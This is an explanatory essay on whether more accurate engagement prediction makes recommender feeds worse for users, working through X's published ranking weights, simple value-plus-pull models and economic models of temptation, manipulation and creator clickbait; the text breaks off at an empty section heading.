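# Does better engagement prediction make recommender systems worse for their users?

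## How feeds are ranked and what the claim about accuracy says

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a user sees and in what order. Social networks use one to fill a feed, video services to choose the next clip, and online shops to suggest products. Many of the largest systems rank items by engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, plays and time spent. A company can log engagement for every user within seconds, but it has no such record of whether a post did its reader any good. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system is designed to increase in place of the value that matters.

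Platforms put a lot of engineering work into predicting engagement more accurately, but it is not obvious that users benefit. More accurate click predictions may bring users better posts, or just posts that are better at drawing clicks.

### One post's route through a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its ranking code, first in 2023 and several times in 2026. Suppose an amateur astronomer posts a photo of a comet, and an hour later a user who does not follow the astronomer opens X's For You tab.

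The system first has to find the photograph among millions of other posts. X describes two sources of candidates: the accounts a user follows, and a retrieval model that searches posts from everyone else. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of the code backwards from the finished timeline and reported a pool of about 1,700 posts per request. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts older than 48 hours.

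The photograph survives. A ranking model now estimates how likely this particular user is to take each of a list of actions on it: like it, reply, repost it, follow its author, mute the author, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$S = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Engagement-based ranking means sorting posts by such a sum. X adjusts this sum, for instance by cutting a post's score by a quarter if it comes from an account the user doesn't follow, and then inserts advertisements between the sorted posts.

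X published its current weights in August 2026, after years in which outsiders could only guess at them. Antipov (2026) describes them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5, and copying the post's link 20. Tapping "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, and reporting the post −234. Each weight is multiplied by the chance that this viewer will take that action, and the chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. X's developers added this explanation the next day to correct some readers' conclusion that one report cancels out 468 likes.

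With just two actions and three posts (the probabilities are invented, the weights are X's from August), the sum looks like this:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet photograph | 30% | 2% | 0.5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.25 |
| Attack on a politician | 4% | 8% | 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.42 |
| Guide to a new bus timetable | 12% | 1% | 0.5 × 0.12 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.11 |

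The attack ranks first, although the user is far less likely to like it than either of the others. This order depends on how much a reply counts relative to a like. With the same predictions, the comet would rank first if a reply's weight were below about 2.2. The comet would also move ahead of the attack if the model gave the attack a one-in-200 chance of a "not interested", because the penalty would take 0.216 off its score.

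Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that a feed has two separate parts. The platform predicts how users will react, and it sets weights according to what it judges each reaction to be worth. The claim about accuracy concerns the predictions, but the two tend to change together in practice, so better prediction is only one possible reason for a feed to change after an update. X gave a reply a weight of 13.5 in 2023 and 5 in August 2026. Mick, a practitioner who read the code released in early December, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for "not interested" had grown from −43.2 to −55.72 since August.

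Instagram's main feed uses the same kind of weighted sum. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built part of this system at Meta, report in *Baseline and Incremental* that an automated search sets the weights by trying values on live users and tracking a few headline metrics. The measure they prefer is the number of sessions, or how often people come back. How much a like counts therefore depends on another measure of engagement, taken over a longer period.

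### What accuracy means, and what has improved it

Prediction accuracy is how closely predicted engagement matches actual engagement. Engineers usually check it offline first, by training a model on older logs and comparing its predictions with what users did later.

One common measure is log loss, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what then happened and averages it over millions of cases. Lower is better. If the user liked the comet post, a model that had predicted a 30% chance of a like scores 1.20 on that case, and a model that had predicted 60% scores 0.51. Another measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model rated a randomly chosen post the user liked above a randomly chosen post the user ignored, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

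AUC measures only how well a model orders posts, which is a limitation when a ranker adds several predictions together. If a model doubled all its reply probabilities, its AUC for replies would stay the same, but the feed would change as if the platform had doubled the weight on replies. These rankers also need calibrated predictions, meaning that about 10% of the posts with a predicted 10% chance of a like should get one.

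A prediction can also be accurate without containing much information about the post. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's past like rate, so much of what the model has learned there is which viewers give likes often.

Offline tests are also limited because the logs record reactions only to posts that the old system showed, so they can't be used to measure how users would have responded to a different feed. Platforms therefore run live tests, in which random groups of users get different versions. In the Instagram experiments, each version went to 3% of traffic, and the engineers compared results over the same week. The effects on return visits are tiny. Giving weight to the predicted chance that a viewer shares a post outside Instagram raised such shares by 31% and sessions by 0.047%, which is a meaningful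 gain for a company with Instagram's audience. The gains do not always last. Instagram launched one new term after it raised sessions by 0.066%, but eight weeks later, after the other weights had changed, the increase was no longer detectable.

Neither kind of test measures value to users. A model that predicted every reply correctly and with certainty would have a perfect log loss even if users later regretted replying. A live test that measures sessions does detect people leaving the service, but it cannot distinguish users who return because they are satisfied from those who return out of habit.

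Accuracy has improved with longer records of each user's behaviour, larger models that process those records as sequences, and, more recently, language models that process the posts themselves. *2026*, a company post on Meta's results (Meta, 2026), gives an example from advertising, where the ranking problem is much the same. In late 2025, Meta doubled the number of processors it used to train its main ads model, adopted a new sequence-learning design and gave the model longer user histories. Meta attributes a 3.5% increase in ad clicks on Facebook to these changes combined.

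X has made a similar change. Its 2023 ranker was a neural network that took in several thousand features describing the user, the author, the post and past engagement. Its 2026 ranker is a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, adapted from the language model Grok. Language models also label content. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, Grok could attach 13 annotations to every post, some of which fed the filters and the ranking model. The public code turns this labelling off by default, so outsiders cannot tell how much X relied on it in production. Such labels should help most with new posts that nobody has clicked on yet. Bekavac and Mayer also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that Meta is working on merging language models with its recommenders.

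### Four answers to what a user wants

"What users want" can mean at least four things. Engagement is what users do on the service. Revealed preferences are what their behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences are what they say they want. Wellbeing is how well their lives go, which researchers usually measure with surveys of mood, life satisfaction or mental health.

For example, a nurse who checks her feed during breaks might reply most often to a columnist who infuriates her. When she has time to choose, she ignores the feed and goes straight to a baking account. In a survey, she says she would like more foreign news. Her mood is best in the weeks when the feed shows her posts from a local running club, because they get her out of the house. A feed ranked by engagement puts the columnist first. Her revealed preference is for baking, her stated preference is for foreign news,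 and the running club does the most for her wellbeing.

Engagement and revealed preference are the easiest to confuse, because both come from behaviour. Her replies show what she does once the columnist is in front of her, but not that she would pick the columnist over the baking. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) gives ordinary examples of this difference: people reply because they are angry, click because they need more information to judge an item, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. The paper treats value as a hidden quantity and different actions as stronger or weaker evidence of it. In the model it fitted on Twitter, a retweet was better evidence that a user valued a post than a reply was, and a reply was better evidence than a click.

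X appears to have reached a similar view of some replies. Mick reports that X's code now labels posts that fish for replies, and that X says predicted replies add nothing to such a post's score in the home timeline. One switch is missing from the public code, so the rule may not be in effect yet.

Like engagement, the other three notions are imperfect measures of real value. The nurse may name foreign news because it sounds respectable, and she may go to the baking account out of habit. Her good weeks may have more to do with the weather than with the running club. Studies of recommenders use all three as measures, and a result on one may not hold for the others.

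### Decision markets and futarchy

Similar worries arise outside social media about decision markets, whose prices forecast an outcome under each available option to help guide the choice. The economist Robin Hanson's *Futarchy* proposes a form of government based on these markets. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, speculators bet on which policies will raise it, and a proposal becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would. Suppose the proposal is a road toll. Some traders bet on what the welfare measure will be if the toll is introduced, others bet on what it will be if the toll is not, and the market cancels the bets whose condition is not met. If the first price is 104 and the second is 101, the toll becomes law.

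A recommender works in the same way, with a forecaster scoring the options on a metric and the system acting on the top score. Hanson's slogan is to vote on values and bet on beliefs, and in a feed the weights correspond to the vote and the predictions to the bets. If more accurate forecasts move a feed away from what is good for its users, more accurate forecasts of a welfare index could in principle have a similar effect on a government.

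### The claim in its weak and its strong form

*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), claims that as an algorithm gets better at reading behaviour, it drifts further from what the user cares about. "Drifts further" can mean two things, which people often confuse.

The weak claim is that more accurate prediction widens the proxy gap, which is how much higher the chosen option scores on the proxy than on real value when both are measured on the same scale. The strong claim is that more accurate prediction causes proxy damage, which is a fall in real value that occurs because the system optimizes harder for the proxy.

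The three posts show how the two can diverge. Suppose an older model puts the chance of a reply to the attack on the politician at 4%, when the true chance is 8%. The attack then scores 0.22, so the comet post ranks first with 0.25. A better model corrects the error and ranks the attack first. Suppose also that value is measured on the same scale as the score, and that the comet post is worth 0.20 to the user.

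| Post on top | Engagement score | Value to the user | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet (older model) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Attack (better model), if it is worth 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Attack (better model), if it is worth 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Attack (better model), if it is worth 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

If the attack is worth 0.40, both claims are false in this case, because the gap has narrowed and the user is better off. If it is worth 0.30, the gap has more than doubled, but the user is still better off than with the comet. Accuracy has harmed the user only if the attack is worth 0.10, the lowest of the three values.

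The weak claim can be true even if users benefit. If every unit of engagement brought half a unit of value, any improvement that raised engagement would widen the gap between the two but also raise value. The strong claim also requires that the extra posts a better model finds are worse for the user than the ones they displace. Better accuracy can also help users, because the sum includes predictions of displeasure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback in the 2023 code because users who spend a little time marking what they dislike can improve their feeds. A model that predicts those marks better will act on them sooner.

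Evidence for the weak claim has to compare at least two levels of accuracy and measure both the engagement and the value of the items each version ranks highest. An audit of a single feed shows only that a gap exists on the day of the audit. The research behind the Stanford HAI article, which is an audit of this kind, surveyed 715 X users about their values and found that posts at odds with those values were more likely to be amplified into the For You feed than posts in line with them. That is evidence of misalignment, but the study as described did not vary accuracy, so it cannot show the gap growing as prediction improves. Measuring the gap also requires a common scale, and since likes and life satisfaction have different units, any conversion between them involves a choice.

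The strong claim can be tested without a conversion, by checking whether a measure of value goes down. The cleanest test would randomly assign users to a more or less accurate predictor, keep the weights and the pool of posts the same, and then ask users how satisfied they are or how they feel. Platforms rarely publish such clean tests. A holdback experiment, which freezes the system for a random group while everyone else gets the updates, comes fairly close, but the updates usually combine better predictions with new weights. Switching to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first and makes no predictions, changes even more, including how fresh the posts are and often whose posts appear. Experiments that alter the weights test how good the proxy is, without changing accuracy. If satisfaction fell when only accuracy increased, that would support the strong claim. If satisfaction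 rose, the strong claim would be false for that system and that measure of value, but the weak claim could still be true, because engagement might have risen more.

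## Models of when better prediction helps or harms users

In the three-post example, the outcome depended on whether the post the better predictor found was worth more to the user than the one it displaced. A formal model can extend this comparison to a whole pool of posts, but only under assumptions about why people engage.

A simple model gives every post two properties. Its value, $V$, is what the post is worth to the user. Its pull, $B$, is everything else that makes the user react to it, such as an insulting tone or a headline that withholds the answer. Engagement is the sum of the two:

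$$E = V + B$$

Value and pull are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Under these assumptions, engagement is a decent proxy for value, with a correlation of 0.71. The pool of posts is fixed, so the model leaves out creators who adapt to the ranking.

### An upgrade that predicts only the pull

Suppose the old ranker can detect which topics a user cares about but not the tone of a post. Its score, $s$, captures 64% of the variance of value and none of the variance of pull. The new ranker has the same information about value and also measures pull exactly, perhaps because a language model processes the text. Its score is $s + B$. Each score is the best possible prediction of engagement from the information available to that ranker.

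The correlation between a score and another quantity is their covariance divided by both standard deviations. The old score has a variance of 0.64. Its covariance with value is also 0.64, because the errors of a best prediction are uncorrelated with the prediction. Its covariance with engagement is the same, because pull adds nothing to it. The new score's variance and its covariance with engagement are both 0.64 + 1 = 1.64, but its covariance with value is still 0.64. Engagement itself has a variance of 2.

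| | Old ranker | New ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with engagement | 0.64 / (√0.64 × √2) = 0.566 | 1.64 / (√1.64 × √2) = 0.906 |
| Correlation with value | 0.64 / √0.64 = 0.800 | 0.64 / √1.64 = 0.500 |
| Engagement of the top post, in standard deviations | 0.566 × 2.508 = 1.42 | 0.906 × 2.508 = 2.27 |
| Value of the top post, in standard deviations | 0.800 × 2.508 = 2.01 | 0.500 × 2.508 = 1.25 |

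The lower two rows assume that the ranker shows the highest-scoring of 100 posts. According to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean. When all the quantities are normal, multiplying 2.508 by the correlation between the ranker's score and another quantity gives the top post's average on that quantity, in standard deviations above the mean.

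An offline test would show a large gain in accuracy, and a live test would show more engagement, but the top post is worth 38% less to the user. The new ranker has as much information about value as the old one, but posts with a strong pull now compete for the single top slot. For example, a post with $s = 2$ and no pull ranks below a post with $s = 1$ and a pull of 1.5.

In this model each unit of value adds exactly one unit of engagement, so the two are on the same scale. With the upgrade, the engagement of the top post rises from 2.01 to 3.21. The proxy gap equals the pull of the chosen post, since $E - V = B$, and it grows from 0 to 1.96. Both the weak and the strong claim are true of this upgrade.

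### Accuracy about value and accuracy about the rest of engagement

The upgrade did harm because all of its extra accuracy was about pull. Let $f$ be the share of the variance of value that a ranker captures, and $g$ the share of the variance of pull. The same steps then give

$$\text{accuracy} = \sqrt{\frac{f+g}{2}}, \qquad \text{value of top post} = \frac{2.51\,f}{\sqrt{f+g}}, \qquad \text{proxy gap} = \frac{2.51\,g}{\sqrt{f+g}}$$

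where accuracy means the correlation between score and engagement. Accuracy depends only on the sum of $f$ and $g$, while value depends on how that sum divides. A ranker with full information about value and none about pull has an accuracy of 0.71 and picks posts worth 2.51. A ranker with full information about pull and none about value has exactly the same accuracy, but its picks are worth 0, the same as posts chosen at random. Log loss and AUC for engagement would be identical for the two.

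| What the upgrade adds | Accuracy | Value of top post | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All information about pull (the case above) | 0.57 → 0.91 | 2.01 → 1.25 | 0 → 1.96 |
| The missing information about value, with no information about pull | 0.57 → 0.71 | 2.01 → 2.51 | 0 → 0 |
| The missing information about value, with pull already measured | 0.91 → 1.00 | 1.25 → 1.77 | 1.96 → 1.77 |
| Equal amounts about value and pull, from an even start | 0.57 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 1.61 | 1.00 → 1.61 |

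In this model, predicting value more accurately always helps the user and never widens the gap. The last row has the same increase in accuracy as the first, but value and the gap both rise by 60%, so only the weak claim is true there.

Most real upgrades probably add some information of each kind, because ranking models train on recorded reactions, and a reaction doesn't come labelled as value or pull. For a small upgrade, value rises if

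$$\frac{\text{gain in } f}{\text{gain in } g} > \frac{f}{f+2g}$$

If a ranker already captures equal shares of value and pull, the right-hand side is one third, so users benefit as long as an upgrade captures more than one extra percentage point of value for every three of pull. The old ranker had no information about pull, which makes the right-hand side 1, so the upgrade would have had to add more information about value than about pull to benefit users. A crude ranker that happens to rely on good signals is therefore the easiest to make worse. Even a perfect predictor of engagement picks posts worth 1.77, less than the old ranker's 2.01.

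A larger pool of posts increases every gain and loss in the table by the same proportion. With the roughly 1,700 posts in X's pool, the figure of 2.51 becomes about 3.4.

Information about pull harms users only when a platform's score rewards pull. A platform that could measure pull separately could subtract it from the score instead. *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) argues more generally that developers should keep accurate prediction as a tool and write social welfare into the objective. But a platform that logs only engagement observes the sum of value and pull, not each separately.

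### When the bell curve or the straight line fails

The reassuring cases above depend on two assumptions that may not hold for a feed. One is that posts with extreme pull are rare. Under a normal distribution, only about one post in a billion has a pull more than six standard deviations above the mean.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines the adage that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. It models a metric as the sum of a goal and a discrepancy, which correspond to value and pull, and calculates how the average goal among options whose metric exceeds a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If both parts are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the average goal keeps rising with the threshold, even though the correlation between metric and goal among the remaining options fades to zero.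 Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". For example, if the goal has twice the variance of the discrepancy and the two are uncorrelated, each extra unit of the metric brings, on average, two thirds of a unit of the goal.

In their other example, very large discrepancies are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal is low, so the average goal instead falls towards zero as the threshold rises. On a feed, a small number of posts would attract enormous engagement and be nearly worthless, and a ranker good enough to find them would show little else. The calculation doesn't vary accuracy, because it raises selection pressure on a metric that is already known exactly. But it shows that the shape of the tails can decide whether pursuing a proxy harder helps or hurts, and neither this paper nor the worked model establishes which shape real feeds have.

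The second assumption is that value rises linearly with engagement. Value may instead peak at a moderate level of engagement, if dull and compulsive posts are both worth little. Suppose value is highest for posts 1.5 standard deviations above average engagement and falls with the square of the distance from that point. Suppose also that the ranker's errors are random and unrelated to value or pull. With 100 posts to choose from, better prediction then raises the value of the top-ranked post until predicted and actual engagement correlate at about 0.69. Beyond that, further accuracy lowers value because the top-ranked post tends to be more engaging than the level at which value peaks, although even perfect prediction remains much better than a random choice.

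In this example, engagement and value correlate at 0.90 across the whole pool of posts. A platform that surveyed users about ordinary posts would conclude that engagement was an excellent proxy for value, because the proxy fails only on the few posts that an accurate ranker puts at the top.

### Models that compare what the platform maximises

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) suggest why value might peak. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host takes the bowl away.

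The user in their model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as the user's real ones. The user views items one at a time. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this probability moreishness. If the impulsive side stays quiet, the reflective side decides whether to leave. It gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough, and $q$ is the probability after each item that it still wants more. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. For a user who visits at all, the averages per session are

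$$\text{net value} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second covers the rest, when the user's impulsive side keeps the session going and the user only loses time.

Suppose $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$. If $q$ is 0.875 and nothing is moreish, the user views eight items on average and gains 8. If $q$ is 0.8 and $p$ is 0.75, the user also views eight items on average, five wanted and three unwanted, but gains 2. A platform that tracks only average session length can't distinguish the two cases.

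In one of their examples, the value of each item rises with how moreish the content is, as it might for gripping documentaries. The numbers below are invented to fit that example, with $q = 0.5$, $W = 1$ and $\bar v = 1.5 + 2p$.

| Moreishness | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Above 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

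Engagement and value to the user rise together at first. Then engagement keeps rising while value falls, until visits are no longer worthwhile and the user quits. A platform that maximises session length stops just before the user would quit, which leaves the user gaining nothing from the visit.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, the more engaging content must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item. A long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done is an example of the second case. They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for the user if no content is very moreish and all content has about the same value. For example, if moreishness never exceeds 5% and the average value of items stays within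 0.05 of 2, a user whose ideal session has eight items and is worth about 8 loses at most about 0.9.

The platform in this model aims to make its users happy and fails only because it judges happiness by behaviour. Prediction accuracy doesn't vary in the model, because the platform is assumed to find the content that maximises engagement. Still, a more accurate predictor should bring a real platform closer to that content. Whether this helps users depends on the two conditions, and a service full of autoplaying clips seems unlikely to meet the one about moreishness.

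The model also implies that visits are better evidence of value to the user than time spent, because the reflective side decides whether to open the app. That favours a measure like Instagram's count of sessions, at least for users who don't open the app out of habit. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently show substantially higher long-run retention than users with chronological ones. In the model, this suggests that engagement ranking has not pushed most users to the quitting point. It doesn't show that they are near the peak, because users in the table keep coming back until net value falls to zero.

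*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) uses a sum similar to $V + B$. Each item has an "enrichment", which is its real value, and a "temptation", which is unrelated to that value. The user picks the option with the highest weighted sum of the two. The options include something outside the platform, such as studying or scrolling elsewhere. This model describes which item a user picks, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues model how long a user stays.

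A well-meaning platform shouldn't rank purely by enrichment, because users may take the outside option instead of watching what it recommends. One of the three researchers, for example, rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The best policy recommends the item that yields the most enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user picks something else. For a student who ought to be revising, this can mean recommending nothing tempting, or nothing at all. The policy needs good estimates of how tempting each item is, so better predictions of temptation can help the user. In simulations and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, it did better than ranking by past choices or by enrichment alone. Anwar and colleagues say that their results fit YouTube and Netflix better than feeds such as X, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

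Engagement can mislead a platform even when users aren't tempted. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose what is best for them, but the platform counts a click the same whether the user mildly likes the item or loves it. On each visit the platform recommends two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items have moderate value for everyone, while niche items have negative value for most users and very high value for a small fraction. The platform doesn't know which users are in that fraction.

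If niche enthusiasts are a small enough fraction of users, the policy that maximises engagement is to recommend two popular items on every visit. Besbes and colleagues propose an alternative, PEAR, which starts with one popular and one niche item. It continues with the mix for users who keep choosing the niche item and switches everyone else to popular items. The results below are for the limit where niche enthusiasts are very rare, with the value of a popular item set to 1.

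| Weight on the next visit relative to this one | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform loses almost nothing by running the experiment, because it is short. The formulas imply that a user without the niche taste sees the mixed recommendations for only about 1.1 visits on average.

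Practically all of the 54% gain goes to the niche's enthusiasts, and everyone else loses a little during the test. The model fixes the average value of niche items across all users at zero, so the rarer the enthusiasts are, the more each one must value the niche. If they make up 1% of users, each values it at 99, against 1 for a popular item. Besbes and colleagues relax some of their assumptions in simulations, using a cruder policy that starts without knowing how tastes are distributed. When high niche values are rare enough, this policy also raises value while giving up little engagement. The paper leaves for future work inconsistent preferences of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues study.

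The model compares two policies and has no parameter for prediction accuracy. But the platform learns more about each user under the policy that is better for users. Users lose out in this model because the platform has too little reason to learn their tastes, which is close to the opposite of the worry that it predicts them too well.

### Models that vary what the platform knows

The published model closest to the strong claim comes from economics. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) ask what happens to shoppers when a platform learns which products look better than they are, a property they call glossiness. An earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), gives the details.

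A platform offers one product at a time, at a price it chooses. Each product is of either high or low quality, and the user learns which by using it. The user eventually notices the flaws in a low-quality product, but some low-quality products start out glossy, and the user sees no flaws until the gloss wears off. High-quality products are never glossy. Before AI, the platform knows no more than the user. It offers the product that the user thinks is best and charges exactly what the user expects it to be worth. That expectation is right on average, so the user breaks even on average.

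With AI, the platform can tell from data on similar customers which products start out glossy, and the user doesn't realise it can. It can use this information to steer the user away from glossy products, which it knows are bad, or to push them. If the gloss fades fast, pushing them is unprofitable because the user soon finds out and stops buying. The platform therefore avoids them, and the user gains because the remaining products are better than the user believes. If the gloss lasts, the lack of bad news makes the user increasingly confident, and the platform can raise the price.

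Suppose a user initially gives a face cream a 50% chance of being good and knows that half of all bad creams are glossy. After a long time without bad news, a user who applies Bayes' rule correctly will raise that chance to 67%. If the cream is glossy and the gloss never fades, the user is then paying 0.67 for something worth 0.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that users gain from the platform's extra information when gloss fades quickly enough and lose when it fades slowly enough, while the platform profits in both cases. They also prove that adding products makes users worse off when gloss is lasting, there are already enough products, and the user has little idea which are good. In the worked model, a larger pool always helped as long as the ranker had some information about value, but here it gives the platform more glossy products to pick from.

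This model varies the platform's information directly, and the new information is about something like pull. Because glossy products are always bad in the model, this information also reveals their quality, so the harm in the second case comes from how the platform uses it. The platform maximises sales revenue rather than clicks. The harm depends on users not suspecting anything. If they understood what the platform could see, they could treat any unexpected offer as a warning, and the platform could then make no use of its information. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether users will adapt this way over time. For a feed, the model suggests that the harm may depend on how quickly people notice that a kind of post is bad for them. A misleading headline disappoints within seconds, but followers may take much longer to leave an account that makes them a little angrier each week.

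In other models, greater accuracy can cause harm for reasons unrelated to a flawed proxy. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, welfare can fall once AI advice becomes accurate enough, because people stop making the effort that sustains shared knowledge. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) models competing providers of predictions. When the data available to all of them improves, their incentives change in ways that can leave users as a group worse off.

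*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), a study of Netflix, includes a small model with the recommender's accuracy as a parameter. The model has a hit, a moderately popular title and an obscure one, and each viewer has a favourite among the three. The recommender identifies that favourite with a probability that rises with accuracy, and otherwise recommends the hit. Viewers are somewhat more likely to choose a recommended title because they don't have to search for it.

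Engagement always rises with accuracy in this model, because some viewers who would have ignored the hit and watched nothing now see their favourite and watch it. The average quality of the match between viewers and what they watch can rise or fall. Viewers who switch from the hit to their favourite raise it, but viewers who would otherwise have watched nothing may lower it, because they often only slightly like what they now watch.

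A fall in that average would not by itself be proxy damage. Somebody who watches a film they mildly enjoy instead of watching nothing is better off, even though they bring the average down. They would be worse off only if the film was worth less to them than an evening without it and they watched it because of the recommendation. The model allows for such cases if the boost from a recommendation is only a nudge, but each of these viewers can't lose more than the size of the nudge.

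## Models and evidence on how creators respond to the ranking

The models above leave out how a ranking can change what people post. Creators can see which of their posts do well. If the amateur astronomer gets 40 replies to a comet photograph and 900 to one with a caption mocking people who think the Earth is flat, the next caption will probably mock somebody too. Engagement ranking can therefore harm users by making the pool of available posts worse, as well as by choosing worse posts from a given pool.

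Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes ranking as a selection environment that rewards some messages. People who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. The article is a commentary with no new data, but its argument affects how to interpret experiments. If a platform gives some users a chronological feed, those users still see posts that creators wrote with the ranked feed in mind, so comparing them with users of the ranked feed would miss any harm that both groups share.

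### Quality, tricks and the point at which users walk away

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game between creators. Each creator makes one post and decides how much quality, $q$, and how many gaming tricks, $g$, to put into it. Quality might come from checking facts, and a trick might be an insulting or sensational phrase. In their simplest example,

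$$\text{engagement} = q + g, \qquad \text{value to the user} = \alpha + q - \frac{g}{t}, \qquad \text{cost to the creator} = q + \gamma g$$

Here $\alpha$ is the value of a post made with no effort, $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks, and $\gamma$ is the cost of a unit of tricks, which is less than the cost of a unit of quality. A creator earns 1 if the platform recommends their post. Users can tell what a post is worth to them and ignore it if its value is negative. The platform knows this, so it recommends the most engaging post that the user would accept.

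Suppose there are two creators, tricks are free, and $\alpha$ and $t$ are both 1. A creator who puts in 0.5 units of quality can add 1.5 units of tricks before the user's value reaches zero. The tricks cost nothing and raise engagement from 0.5 to 2, so both creators add as many as users will tolerate. A creator can then beat the other only with more quality, which makes room for still more tricks. No single level of quality is stable, because a rival could go slightly higher and win. In equilibrium each creator picks a level at random between 0 and 1. The recommended post then has these averages:

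| What the platform recommends | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most engaging acceptable post | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| An acceptable post at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The acceptable post with the most quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Under random recommendations, effort doesn't get creators recommended more often, so they make none and users get the basic value of 1. Engagement ranking leads creators to produce as much quality as ranking by quality would, but the tricks cancel all the benefit. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendations whenever all users have the same tolerance and $\alpha$ is positive. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, users get nothing under either rule.

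Users in this model never do worse than they would without the feed, because they can always ignore a post. They lose only the benefit the feed could have given them. Real users could lose more, because they often can't judge a post until they have opened it, which is why misleading headlines work.

The result can reverse when users differ in their tolerance for tricks, because a post with as many tricks as the less tolerant users will accept still has some value for the more tolerant ones. In a second example, the tricks are moreishness, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two types of user in which engagement ranking does better than random recommendations, and others in which it does worse. It does better only when the two types have fairly similar tolerances.

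When users' tolerances take many widely spaced values, each creator can realistically win only a small group of users, so creators gain little from investing in quality. In one such case, ranking by engagement produces less engagement than ranking by quality would. A platform that cared only about engagement would then have a reason to rank by quality, if it could measure it.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in this model, when users are equally tolerant of tricks, the average quality of what they consume falls as tricks take more effort, because creators put more of their effort into tricks. They suggest that publishing a ranking formula, as X has done, could raise quality by making the formula easier to game. But higher quality doesn't necessarily mean more value to users. In the worked example, if a unit of tricks takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, average quality falls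 from 0.67 to 0.14, while value to the user rises from 0 to 0.08 because some creators now stop adding tricks before they reach the limit of what users will accept.

The model also predicts that posts with more tricks tend to have higher quality, since users need a reason to put up with the tricks. Immorlica and colleagues checked this with survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users about posts in their own feeds. They used the author's apparent anger to measure tricks and the number of likes to measure quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a doubtful measure of quality here because they are a form of engagement, and the data would look the same if anger attracted likes regardless of quality.

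### Low-quality news on feeds with and without ranking

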